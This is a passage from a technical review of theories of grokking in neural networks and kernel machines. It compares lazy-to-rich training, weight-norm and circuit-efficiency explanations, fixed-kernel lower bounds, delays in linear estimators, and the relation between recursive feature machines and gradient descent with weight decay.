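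*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as a special case of poor initialization in the lazy regime. The important quantity is the size of the initial weights relative to the target, which an experimenter can reduce by scaling up the target or by scaling down the inputs, the initial weights or the output.

None of this explains why the change is sudden. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that it can be, for networks with large initial weights and a small weight decay λ. They assume that the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a constant only multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Let the initial weights be s times a fixed vector $\bar\theta$. While the weights are large, a slight turn in their direction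 is enough to fit the training set, so they keep almost the same direction as weight decay shrinks them:

$$\theta(t) \approx s\,e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta .$$

The network stays lazy as long as the factor $s\,e^{-\lambda t}$ is large. That factor reaches 1 at time

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log s .$$

Lyu and colleagues prove that, in two-class classification, a network at any fixed fraction of t* still matches the best classifier its initial tangent kernel allows. By any fixed multiple of t* greater than 1, it has moved to a solution that maximizes its own margin, which is roughly the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers for weights of a given size. The transition's share of the total time therefore shrinks toward zero as s grows. The proof assumes continuous-time training and smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover the common ReLU.

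Their experiments on addition modulo 97 did use a ReLU network, with 40% of the table for training. The network fitted the training set within a million steps, but test accuracy jumped to 100% only after about ten times as many. With their learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001, weight decay alone would take 1/(0.002 × 0.0001), or 5 million, steps to shrink the weights by a factor of e, which is the right order of magnitude for the delay. Larger initial weights and smaller weight decay each postponed the jump. Without weight decay, the network still eventually generalized perfectly, but gradually.

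The later solution is not necessarily better. Lyu and colleagues used this fact to construct a classification problem in which the early, kernel-like solution generalizes and the late one overfits. Test accuracy was perfect at first and then dropped suddenly, which they call "misgrokking". This is good evidence for the mechanism, because they used the theory to find a phenomenon that nobody had been looking for.

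*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a similar analysis, in which the network converges quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one. It treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up this drift.

### The size of the weights

An older explanation, proposed by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark in *Omnigrok* (2022), attributes the delay mainly to the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. When they plot the losses against the weight norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high below some critical norm and low everywhere above it. The test loss is U-shaped, low only in a narrow band that they call the "Goldilocks zone". A network that starts with its norm above this band fits its training data while the norm is still too high, and generalizes once weight decay has brought the norm down into the band. The delay is the time weight decay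 takes to do this, so larger initial weights or weaker weight decay should lengthen it. By starting with large weights, they produced grokking on tasks well outside arithmetic, including recognizing handwritten digits and classifying film reviews.

Lyu and colleagues confirmed both effects on modular addition but objected to the explanation. In a homogeneous network, doubling every weight multiplies all the output scores by the same number, so the same class still scores highest. The network can therefore represent the same classifiers at any weight norm. Since the norm alone cannot make a solution good or bad, the explanation has to come from how training reaches that solution.

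Kumar and colleagues object more directly, having trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay and found that it grokked while its weight norm rose. They think the norm matters in other experiments because large initial weights make a network lazy, as a large output scale or small labels would. This seems to me to explain the correlation between norm and grokking, but weight decay still matters because it affects how soon and how sharply the lazy phase ends. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation as widely observed and its causal direction as unclear.

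### Circuits that compete for weight

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) observe in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay penalizes some ways of computing an answer more than others. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Suppose a network can develop one circuit that memorizes the training examples and another that works out the answers by a general rule. Either can produce the right scores on the training set, but weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, which produces equally large scores from smaller weights. If the memorizing circuit forms quickly and the more efficient general circuit forms slowly, training accuracy rises first, and test accuracy follows as the general circuit takes over.

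The memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it needs more weight to memorize each additional example, while the general circuit needs the same weight for any number of examples. At some critical size the two are equally efficient. Above that size, training should favor the general circuit, and more strongly as the amount of data increases. This fits the observation that the delay shrinks as training sets grow.

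This explanation leads to predictions that the others do not obviously make. A network that has already grokked should lose its test accuracy if training continues on a subset of the data smaller than the critical size, an effect called "ungrokking". Its final accuracy should not depend on the strength of the weight decay, because that strength does not affect which circuit is penalized less. Near the critical size, a network should show a delayed rise to only partial accuracy, called "semi-grokking". Varma and colleagues, who named both effects, confirmed all three predictions in one-layer transformers.

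They trained with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately. Their tests of the mechanism therefore don't cover grokking without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues cite their rising-norm example against this explanation as well.

### A formula for the length of the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, combine a contest between solutions with shrinking weights to estimate how many steps the delay lasts. Let $T_{\text{mem}}$ be the step at which the network has fitted its training set and $T_{\text{grok}}$ the step at which it generalizes, with weights $\theta_{\text{mem}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ before and after the jump. Their law is

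$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}\right).$$

The symbol Θ means that the delay matches the expression up to constant factors. The rate γ is how fast the optimizer shrinks the weights per step. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), γ equals the learning rate times the weight decay, and for AdamW it is at least that. In the AdamW experiments, the learning rate times the weight decay was 0.001, and the measured γ was 0.00141. The squared norm fell by a factor of 7.5 to 28.5. If the hidden constant were 1, the law would give delays of roughly 1,400 to 2,400 steps.

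They tested the law on 293 training runs. The delay was inversely proportional to the weight decay (R² = 0.97) and to the learning rate (R² = 0.92), and it rose with the logarithm of the norm ratio (correlation 0.91). They also tried sparse parity, where the answer is whether a few particular input bits contain an odd number of ones. On this task, the norm was larger at the end than when the network had fitted the data, and all 15 runs generalized without delay, as the law predicts. Forecasts made at the moment of memorization were off by an average of 34.6% across 60 random seeds.

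These close fits distinguish between the theories less than they seem to. Lyu and colleagues' formula also contains the inverse of the weight decay multiplied by the logarithm of a weight scale, so a delay that halves when weight decay doubles supports both theories. The derivation also treats the network as linear in its weights near a solution, with fixed features. It formally requires a width far above 2,000, but the networks had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues reply that the norm followed an exponential decay almost perfectly in every run. That supports their description of the norm but does not show that the shrinking norm produces the new features.

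The law also applies only to training with weight decay. The predicted delay becomes infinite as weight decay goes to zero, yet Power and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both saw networks grok without weight decay. Grokking doesn't generally require AdamW either. In the 2026 experiments, plain SGD failed at the settings where AdamW produced grokking, but Lyu and colleagues saw networks grok under ordinary gradient descent with a much smaller weight decay.

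### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

The lazy-to-rich explanation is incomplete without a reason why the lazy phase generalizes so badly on modular arithmetic in particular. Mohamadi and colleagues provide one by proving a theorem about kernel methods under two assumptions.

The method chooses its kernel before it sees the data, and it is also permutation equivariant. This means that if we arbitrarily rename the values of a, of b and of the answers, each independently, and train again, we get the same predictor with the names changed. This is natural with one-hot encoding, which gives no number a special position. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that gradient descent and Adam are both equivariant in this sense when training a two-layer network with independent, identically distributed initial weights. The lazy approximation to such a network is therefore equivariant too.

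For a training set of n cells, the theorem bounds the squared error summed over the whole table, averaged over random training sets:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{a,b}\big\|f(a,b)-y(a,b)\big\|^2 \;\ge\; p^2\left(1-\frac{1}{p}-\frac{n}{p^2}\,e^{2/(p-1)}\right).$$

A predictor that gives every answer a score of zero has a total error of p², so the bracket is the share of that error that no kernel of this type can remove. At p = 61 with half the table for training, this share is about 47%. A ridgeless machine makes no error on its training cells, so all of its error falls on the other half, where the average must be at least 93% of the zero predictor's. The bound stays above zero until the training set holds about 95% of the table.

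The proof works by counting dimensions. A kernel machine with n training examples can only combine functions that its kernel and those examples fix in advance, so its predictions lie in a space whose dimension grows with n. Equivariance means that its average error on the real addition table equals its average error over all tables that renaming can produce. These tables point in so many different directions that a small space can be close to only a small share of them, roughly n/p², which is the training fraction.

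The theorem concerns squared error, which can be large even when a predictor always gives the correct answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a similar bound on accuracy as an open problem. For the two kernels in the RFM experiments, the direct calculation for the first round covers accuracy, since it shows that wrong answers score highest in practically every case.

An RFM satisfies the theorem's assumptions only in its first round, before its feature matrix depends on the training labels. After that, the theorem no longer applies because the RFM relearns its kernel, although it remains equivariant throughout. The theorem also doesn't apply to the random circulant features that let a kernel machine generalize in one fit. Those features are fixed in advance, but they break equivariance because they favour one circular order of the numbers over all others.

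A theorem of this kind has to exclude relearned kernels. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that if the kernel could depend on the data, any algorithm would count as a kernel method, because the kernel could be defined as Ψ(x)Ψ(x′), where Ψ is the algorithm's finished predictor.

They also prove that leaving the lazy regime can help. A two-layer network that fits its training set with a nearly maximal margin, relative to its largest weight, generalizes from about $p^{5/3}$ cells, up to constants and logarithmic factors, which is a shrinking share of the table as p grows. But the advantage is modest at the sizes people usually study. Their classification experiments used $2p^{5/3}$ training cells, which would be half the table at p = 61. The theorem also assumes training has produced such a network, and the evidence that gradient descent does so is experimental.

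### When the network's kernel changes

If the explanation is right, the tangent kernel should barely change while the network fits its training data, and change afterwards. Mohamadi and colleagues measured how much the kernel had changed since initialization in two-layer networks and in a one-layer transformer. In both, the change was negligible until the network had fitted the training set, then became very large. In a regression version of the task, the later change was orders of magnitude greater.

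Part of that growth may come from larger weights rather than changed features. The output of their two-layer network is proportional to the cube of the overall weight size, so its tangent kernel is proportional to the fourth power. Doubling every weight would multiply the kernel by 16 without changing any feature. They trained the transformer and the two-layer classifier with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and under that loss weights tend to keep growing after the network fits the training data. This concern applies less to the regression result, because they used squared loss there, which does not push the weights to grow without limit.

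They also found that smaller initial weights close the gap between the training and test curves. The network took longer to generalize even though it skipped the lazy phase, and the gap closed because fitting the training data slowed down even more.

### Whether the recursive feature machine has a lazy phase

Mallinar and colleagues reject all of these as general explanations of the delay, because an RFM has no network weights and its features improve from the first rounds. But RFMs and neural networks differ less over weight decay than they appear to, since a penalty on the AGOP can replace weight decay in networks.

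They extend the objection to their own networks. The similarity between the current AGOP and the final one rose almost linearly from the start for all four operations. The off-diagonal blocks also became more circulant early for multiplication and division, but only after a delay for addition and subtraction. They conclude that they have no significant evidence of a lazy-to-rich transition in these networks.

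That conclusion is weaker than the one about the RFM. A lazy network's output function still changes as it fits the data, and the AGOP depends on that function, so the AGOP can move towards its final form while the tangent kernel stays fixed. In the first round of an RFM, for example, a machine with a fixed kernel produces the AGOP that starts the process. The training settings also matter. Mallinar and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which together shrink the weights 5,000 times faster per step than in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues. A theory that requires large initial weights and small weight decay predicts at most a short lazy phase under these settings. Still, if these networks grokked with hardly any lazy phase, a long one isn't necessary for grokking even in networks.

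Defenders of the network-based explanations can answer that grokking in an RFM refutes the claim that all grokking comes from neural network training, but not claims about why networks grok. Kumar and colleagues write that grokking "can arise" from the transition, and Lyu and colleagues prove that it can under stated conditions. An RFM that groks for another reason contradicts neither. Kumar and colleagues made the same kind of argument against the weight-norm theory, offering as a counterexample a network that groks while its weight norm rises. That example doesn't prove that weight decay never causes a delay.

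They can also point out that the RFM fits their scheme fairly well. Its first round uses a fixed kernel that suits the task badly and fails in the way the theorem requires, and the RFM generalizes only after its kernel has changed. But the kernel is fixed for only one round, and test accuracy stays near zero for about eight. The theorem explains why the RFM fails at first, but not why it still fails in round five, when its features have been changing for several rounds. I think Mallinar and colleagues are right on this point.

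The simpler condition that still holds in both systems is that the model fits its training data faster than it learns the features it needs. An RFM meets this condition trivially because it fits the data exactly in every round. It is still disputed whether a network's features stay the same during the flat stretch or improve throughout it.

We cannot settle this from test performance, even if we refit a kernel machine to the network's current features at every step. An RFM does this refitting, and its test loss stays flat while its features improve. We should instead measure the cosine similarity between the network's current and initial tangent kernels, which ignores overall scale, from the first step until after the jump. If the lazy-to-rich account is right, the similarity should stay near 1 until the training data are fitted and for most of the delay, then drop. If Mallinar and colleagues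 are right, it should fall steadily from early in training. An experimenter would need to repeat this over a range of output scales, because a large enough scale makes any network lazy, and record both when the jump happens and the gap between the curves. A long delay at a small output scale, with the kernel changing direction from the first steps, would show that networks can grok without a lazy phase. Measuring the similarity between an RFM's kernel in each round and its first-round kernel would allow a direct comparison between the two systems.

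## The case that delayed generalization is common to many estimators

Some researchers think generalization can be delayed even without a neural network or learning new features. In their view, test performance lags whenever one process fits the training data quickly and a slower one removes whatever stops the fitted model from generalizing. If they are right, and the delays have the same cause, then grokking in an RFM is an example of something that also happens in much simpler estimators.

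### Gaussian processes and a regression with four weights

Miller and colleagues reported delayed generalization outside neural networks the year before the RFM result. They define grokking broadly, as reaching low error on the training set at some epoch (pass through the data) and similarly low error on held-out data after a substantial gap. The later improvement can be sudden or gradual, and accuracy need not reach 100%.

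The linear regression needed a very particular set-up to grok. The task was to tell whether a number x is positive from four features, x, x², x³ and sin(100x), of which only x is needed. There were two training points, and the training loss included weight decay. The weight on x started at 0.0005 and the other three at 0.9. Held-out accuracy was well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000, and close to it by about epoch 2,000. Without weight decay, the model did not grok within a million epochs. When the weight on x started at 1 and the others at 0, there was almost no gap between training and held-out accuracy.

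The Gaussian processes needed less contrivance. Their kernel was

$$k(x,z) = a\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (x-z)^\top \Theta^{-2}(x-z)\right).$$

Miller and colleagues gradually adjusted the amplitude a and the length scales Θ, using an objective that rewards a good fit and penalizes complexity. One model again had to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and another had to find the parity of three bits hidden among 37 random inputs. Held-out accuracy lagged behind training accuracy in both tasks, and neither model grokked without the complexity penalty. A third Gaussian process, fitted to a sine wave, grokked from only one of three starting points, the one with low error and high complexity.

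They conclude that grokking can happen in any model whose search is guided by error and complexity. If complex solutions that fit the data are easy to reach and simple ones are not, the model finds a complex one first, and the complexity penalty then slowly moves it towards a simple one. They don't claim that this is the only way grokking can happen, and they acknowledge that their complexity measure for Gaussian-process classification is unreliable, because the optimizer changes the measure itself along with the model.

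In the parity model, which has one length scale per input, $\Theta^{-2}$ is a diagonal version of the RFM's feature matrix M. During training, the length scales of the 37 irrelevant inputs grew and those of the three relevant ones shrank, so the kernel learned which inputs to ignore. The parity result therefore does not show that a delay can occur without feature learning. The sine-wave model resembles an RFM in another way, because it fits the training data exactly for every setting of the kernel and only the kernel changes gradually. Testing whether a delay can occur without any such change requires models with fixed features.

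### Two speeds in ridge regression

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that it can. Their model is $f(x) = \theta\cdot\phi(x)$, where φ is a fixed list of m features and θ holds the trainable weights. The labels come from a "teacher" of the same form with weights θ*, and there are fewer training examples than features. Gradient descent with learning rate η minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x_i)-\theta^*\cdot\phi(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

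The gradient of the first term is a weighted sum of the training feature vectors $\phi(x_i)$. It therefore has no effect on $\theta_\perp$, the part of θ perpendicular to all of them. Only weight decay changes that part:

$$\theta_\perp^{(t+1)} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_\perp^{(t)} .$$

The part of θ that the data constrain moves much faster. Along an eigenvector of $\frac1n\sum_i\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ with eigenvalue μ, the error shrinks by a factor of about $1-\eta\mu-\eta\lambda$ per step. The random initial values in $\theta_\perp$ don't affect the training predictions, but they add error on new inputs until weight decay removes them.

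In the default experiment, η = 1, λ = 0.0001, n = 100 and m = 1,000, with random Gaussian features. A typical μ is then about 0.01, so a fitted direction loses 1% of its error per step, and its squared error falls 10,000-fold in about 460 steps. The unconstrained part loses only 0.01% per step. Cutting its squared size by the same factor takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 10{,}000}{2\times 0.0001}\approx 46{,}000 \text{ steps}.$$

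The theorem turns this difference in speed into bounds. Let $t_1$ be the last step at which the training loss is at least ε, and $t_2$ the first step at which the test loss is at most c, for any c ≥ ε. With high probability,

$$t_1 \le \frac{\ln\!\big(6b^2\|\theta^{(0)}\|^2/\varepsilon\big)}{2\eta\,\mu_{\min}}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{(m-n)\,\nu^2}{2\big(\sqrt{c/s}+\|\theta^*\|\big)^2},$$

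and the test loss eventually falls below ε and stays there. Here b is the greatest length of a feature vector, $\mu_{\min}$ the smallest positive μ, ν² the variance of the initial weights, and s the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance over all inputs. The theorem requires enough data, sufficiently more features than examples, and a small λ. The first bound does not depend on λ and the second grows as 1/λ, so the delay can be made as long as one likes. For the default experiment, sharper versions of the bounds put $t_1$ at no more than about 1,500 steps and $t_2$ at no less than about 12,000.

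The measured times followed the bounds closely. The delay grew logarithmically with the size of the initial weights. A smaller training set also lengthened the delay, because the model fit the training data sooner, while the number of features had little effect.

Stronger weight decay shortens the delay, and starting with all weights at zero removes it, because $\theta_\perp$ is then zero from the start. Xu and colleagues point out that gradient descent from zero, without weight decay, reaches the smallest-norm solution that fits the data, the same solution the slow process reaches when λ is small. Solving the linear system directly gives this solution in one step.

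The model may learn very little during the delay. In the default experiment, the teacher's weights have total length 1 across 1,000 features, so a model that always predicts zero has a test loss of 0.001. Xu and colleagues count a test loss of 0.01 as generalization, so the model can reach that threshold just by shrinking its random starting weights toward zero. They also trained both layers of a small neural network and found that the delay depended on the settings in similar ways, but there the target was the zero function. The theorem does cover harder targets if the training set is large enough.

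The test loss also follows a different curve from the RFM's, which had a flat stretch even on a linear time axis. Here the squared size of $\theta_\perp$ halves about every 3,500 steps from the start, so there is no flat stretch. On a logarithmic time axis, which Xu and colleagues use and which is common in plots of grokking, this decay looks like a long plateau followed by a drop.

### Delays without weight decay

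A linear model can also generalize late without weight decay, even when the data determine all its weights. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) studied a linear teacher and student with Gaussian inputs, and counted a prediction as correct when its squared error was below a small threshold. When there are fewer input dimensions than training examples, the data determine every weight, but by chance the training inputs vary little along some directions. The model learns those directions slowly, and errors along them add little to the training loss but count in full towards the test loss.

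Late in training, both losses shrink at the same exponential rate, with the test loss larger by a factor of $1/(1-\sqrt r)^2$. The delay is the time the test loss takes to fall by that factor:

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\sqrt r)\big)}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt r)^2}.$$

With η = 0.01 and a very strict threshold, this gives a delay of about 41 steps for r = 0.1 and about 56,000 for r = 0.9. The delay grows without limit as r approaches 1 and vanishes when data are plentiful. Above r = 1, a student trained without weight decay never generalizes perfectly, because some directions receive no training signal.

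*On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* reduces the idea to two directions.

The 2026 paper keeps the kernel fixed and uses an evaluation that depends only on the direction the model learns more slowly. Generalization can be delayed for arbitrarily long, even though the features don't change.

Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in accuracy in their model is an artefact of the threshold. Nothing special happens to the loss when it crosses the threshold, and the student does not switch from memorizing to understanding. This explanation does not apply to the RFM, because the flat stretch appears in its loss as well as its accuracy.

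In classification, the choice of test points can create the delay. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, trained a linear classifier $w\cdot x+b$ without weight decay on two classes whose ideal boundary passes through the origin. Late in training, the support vectors (the points nearest the boundary) dominate the updates. If one class has more of them, $b$ settles at a nonzero value. The length of $w$ grows logarithmically, so the boundary's distance from the origin, $|b|/\|w\|$, first rises and then shrinks very slowly.

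On ordinary test points, accuracy reached about 100% within roughly 100 epochs. Accuracy fell to 50% and took 100,000 epochs or more to recover only on points very close to the boundary. There was no delay when the two classes had equal numbers of support vectors. Vedantam and colleagues say they do not observe grokking "in its usual form".

They also prove a lower bound on the generalization time that is exponential in the final size of b, minus a correction. The bound explains little of the delay they measured. In their runs with different support-vector ratios, b settled at 0.144 or less, so the bound was below 1.2 steps, but accuracy took about a million epochs to recover in the unbalanced cases.

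### Fixed features on modular arithmetic

Ridge regression generalizes late because it converges slowly to a good solution. The first round of an RFM shows that modular addition has no such solution when the inputs are one-hot and a fixed kernel treats all numbers alike, so waiting longer would not help.

Features that contain the circular order of the numbers avoid this obstacle. *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) gave a linear model fixed Fourier features, which are waves in a and b, and trained it on subtraction modulo 97 with 40% of the table. The correct answer needs only one of these waves. Held-out accuracy was 100% with 1,089 waves available, but it stalled at 91% with 2,401, reached 18.5% with 4,225, and peaked at 6.6% with the largest set. The model generalized promptly or not at all, with no late jump at any size.

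The cause is the weight decay, λ = 0.01. In a direction with eigenvalue μ, it prevents training from removing a fraction $(\lambda/(\mu+\lambda))^2$ of the squared error. When many irrelevant waves are available, a limited sample mixes the correct wave into directions where μ is far below λ, so even the fully trained model is wrong. Kam and colleagues expect a delay to return as λ approaches zero, and their preliminary runs without weight decay are consistent with this.

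This result is consistent with the ridge regression theorem, which requires a small λ and a number of examples that grows with the fourth power of the feature vectors' length. For the larger sets of waves, that would mean millions of examples, up to a constant factor, but the table has only 9,409 cells. The result shows that a fixed feature map is not enough to produce grokking on modular arithmetic at ordinary settings. Similarly, a kernel machine given random circulant features generalizes in a single fit.

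### Two kinds of delay

Slow optimization of the predictor cannot explain the delay in an RFM, because each round solves for the predictor exactly. Ridgeless regression returns the smallest-norm fit for the current kernel, the same kind of solution that the slow process in ridge regression approaches, so weight decay would have no random component to remove.

Two interventions therefore distinguish the two kinds of delay. Solving exactly for the weights removes the delay in the linear models but not in the RFM. Freezing the features doesn't affect the linear models, whose features never change, but it stops an RFM's accuracy from improving. Neural networks can show both kinds of delay at once. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's experiment, the hidden features took time to become useful, and the output layer lagged behind them.

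The length of the delay is a poorer guide to which kind of delay a network has. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) derives a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, for networks whose features change. In this account, weight decay leaves a small training error after the fit, with more of it in directions where the tangent kernel is weak. That error gradually strengthens the kernel in the directions needed for the task, until the held-out predictions change. Networks trained on modular addition over an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays showed the predicted scaling. Fourier structure also continued to develop in the kernel after training accuracy had levelled off. But as the paper points out, linear models with fixed features show the same scaling, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds of delay.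 The mechanism also does not apply to the RFM, because it depends on training error and the RFM has none.

The word "grokking" thus covers two phenomena: a delay in finding good weights for features that are already adequate, and a delay in learning the features. Defenders of the general view could reply that both involve a fast process and a slow one, and that in an RFM the slow one happens to be the change in the feature matrix. This is true, but it adds little to the observation that test accuracy lags behind training accuracy. It does not predict how many rounds the lag lasts or explain why it ends abruptly. Miller and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism that does make predictions, but it relies on a complexity penalty, and the RFM has no explicit one.

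Mallinar and colleagues would have to concede that delayed generalization in the broad sense does not require feature learning. They could still defend their claim about the extreme form on modular arithmetic, where no good solution is available to a fixed kernel that doesn't encode the numbers' order. Ridge regression gives some support to those who attribute grokking to network training, since weight decay controls how quickly it generalizes. But Xu and colleagues caution that nobody has yet rigorously proved that the move from lazy to rich training causes grokking in a network. Their own attempt stalled even when the target was the zero function.

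## How far the recursive feature machine is from gradient descent and weight decay

Mallinar and colleagues reject explanations of grokking that rely on weights or optimizers, because an RFM has no network weights and does not use gradient descent. This describes the algorithm correctly, but the argument would be weaker if alternating between regression and the AGOP were another way of doing what gradient descent with weight decay does. Later theoretical work, some of it by members of the same team, indicates that the two procedures are more similar than they appear.

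### Gradients with respect to inputs and to weights

Take a network whose first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W, and let $\ell_i$ be the loss on training example $x_i$. Write $u_i$ for the derivative of $\ell_i$ with respect to the layer's output $Wx_i$. The chain rule then gives two gradients:

$$\nabla_x \ell_i = W^\top u_i, \qquad \nabla_W \ell_i = u_i x_i^\top .$$

Gradient descent follows $\nabla_W \ell_i$. The AGOP uses only input derivatives, and takes them of the outputs rather than the loss. But both gradients contain the same factor $u_i$, so multiplying the weight gradient by $W^\top$ gives an expression with no weight gradient in it:

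$$W^\top \nabla_W \ell_i = (\nabla_x \ell_i)\, x_i^\top .$$

The feature matrix M also has a counterpart in the network, the neural feature matrix $W^\top W$. The quadratic kernel compares inputs x and z through $x^\top M z$. The network's first-layer weights W map the same inputs to Wx and Wz, whose inner product is $(Wx)^\top(Wz) = x^\top W^\top W z$. Gradient descent changes $W^\top W$ in small steps, while an RFM replaces M outright in every round.

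An RFM replaces M with the power of the AGOP that the neural feature ansatz predicts for $W^\top W$. In the networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained on arithmetic, $W^\top W$ and this power of the AGOP had correlations above 0.92, but a correlation does not explain why a trained network should satisfy the ansatz.

### The Features at Convergence Theorem

*The Features at Convergence Theorem*, by Boix-Adserà, Mallinar, Simon and Belkin, replaces the conjecture with a relation that they can prove. Suppose training minimizes the average loss plus weight decay, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$, and has reached a point where the gradient with respect to W is zero:

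$$\lambda W + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i x_i^\top = 0 .$$

Multiplying from the left by $W^\top$ and rearranging gives the theorem:

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n (\nabla_x \ell_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

The right-hand side, called FACT, contains only the inputs and the gradients with respect to them. An algorithm can therefore be designed to produce the same features as weight decay without computing gradients with respect to the weights. The same proof applies to any later layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, if x is replaced by that layer's input.

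The theorem requires nonzero weight decay and applies only once training has converged. In five-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the correlation between FACT and $W^\top W$ was low for most of training and then rose to nearly perfect. The theorem therefore can't explain a delay by itself. At convergence, though, the theorem holds even in cases where the ansatz fails. Boix-Adserà and colleagues constructed a small regression problem on which the trained $W^\top W$ had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with FACT and less than 0.068 with the AGOP.

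The formula might seem useless for an RFM, which fits its training data exactly and so has loss gradients of zero. The division by λ rescues it. In kernel regression with squared loss and a ridge of nλ, the coefficient of each training example is its remaining error divided by nλ:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{y_i - f(x_i)}{n\lambda}.$$

As λ goes to zero, so does the training error, but the ratio of the error to λ approaches the ridgeless coefficient that an RFM computes. The coefficients of an RFM therefore contain the same information as the small training errors left by a very weak penalty, and the algorithm can have an error signal even when its training loss is zero.

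### Two updates that differ in one factor

Boix-Adserà and colleagues put FACT into the RFM loop in place of the AGOP. Their comparison of the two updates covers kernels of the form $k(x^\top M z)$, which include the quadratic kernel but not the Gaussian one. Let $k'_{ij}$ be the derivative of k at $x_i^\top M x_j$. The AGOP is then

$$G = M\Big[\sum_{i,j}\tau_{ij}\,(\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_j)\,x_i x_j^\top\Big]M, \qquad \tau_{ij} = \frac1n\sum_{l=1}^n k'_{li}\,k'_{lj},$$

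and FACT multiplied by M is

$$Q = M\Big[\sum_{i,j}k'_{ij}\,(\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_j)\,x_i x_j^\top\Big]M .$$

An RFM replaces M with $G^{1/2}$. The FACT version that averages each new matrix with the previous one for stability replaces M with $Q^{1/2}$. The updates differ only in whether they use $\tau_{ij}$ or $k'_{ij}$, both of which measure how similar two training examples are. $k'_{ij}$ compares the examples directly, while $\tau_{ij}$ compares their similarities to the whole training set. If the two factors are proportional, the updates agree up to scale.

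For the quadratic kernel in the first round, $k'_{ij}$ is twice the number of digits that two cells share. Averaged over the whole table, $\tau_{ij}$ is 4/p for each shared digit plus a constant 8/p². At p = 61, that is 0.066 per shared digit plus 0.002, so the two factors start out almost proportional. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked them again at the end of a run of the FACT version modulo 61, where a proportional fit had an R² of 0.987. Neither result covers the rounds in between, which include the flat stretch and the jump.

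From this similarity they conclude that an RFM can be seen as trying to minimize the loss of a kernel machine plus a penalty on the squared weights W, where $M = W^\top W$. A 2024 technical report by Gan and Poggio had made a similar claim, with theory for a single training example. In the ridgeless case, the corresponding problem is to choose the M that minimizes

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(Y^\top K_M^{-1}Y\big) + \operatorname{tr}(M),$$

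where $K_M$ is the matrix of similarities under M. The first term is the squared norm of the smallest predictor that fits every label, and the second equals $\|W\|^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives $M = Q^{1/2}$, provided M is invertible. Any invertible matrix at which the FACT version comes to rest is therefore a stationary point of a problem with a weight penalty.

The FACT version also moves in the same direction as gradient descent. Suppose a direction is an eigenvector of both M and the bracketed sum in Q, with eigenvalue a for the sum. Gradient descent on W, with the predictor refitted at every step, would increase M along this direction if $a > 1$ and decrease it if $a < 1$. The FACT update multiplies M by $\sqrt a$ along this direction, so it increases or decreases M in the same cases. When a is close to 1, the update is approximately a gradient step of fixed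 size.

The RFM therefore approximates something that behaves much like gradient descent with weight decay. The quality of the approximation depends on how similarly the two versions behave in practice.

### How the two versions compare in practice

Boix-Adserà and colleagues ran both versions for 75 rounds on addition modulo 61, with half the table for training. Both generalized after a delay, reaching 100% test accuracy, and both learned block-circulant feature matrices. The matrices differed even though the training and test cells were the same. Boix-Adserà and colleagues take this as a further sign that a generic circulant matrix is enough. The difference also means that the AGOP version follows the penalized problem only loosely.

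Their second task was sparse parity. Each input is a list of 50 entries of equal size and random sign, and the label is the sign of the product of k hidden entries. With k = 4 and 50,000 training examples, both versions found the hidden entries within five rounds. With 25,000 examples, the FACT version improved suddenly, much as neural networks do on this task. So sudden improvement in these machines is not limited to arithmetic tables or circulant matrices. The features in this task were low-rank because only four input directions matter.

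The FACT version also became unstable on parity if the rounds continued after it had solved the task, so Boix-Adserà and colleagues had to stop it early. Gradient descent with small enough steps would have settled near a minimum. The loop takes large steps, and nothing ensures that the penalized loss falls in each round. It therefore agrees with gradient descent only locally, and that agreement can fail even when the solution is good.

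The two versions of the recursive feature machine performed about equally well on ordinary prediction tasks. Across 120 small tabular datasets, mean test accuracy was 85.2% with FACT and 85.1% with the AGOP, compared with 83.7% for a kernel machine without feature learning.

### Penalizing the AGOP in a network

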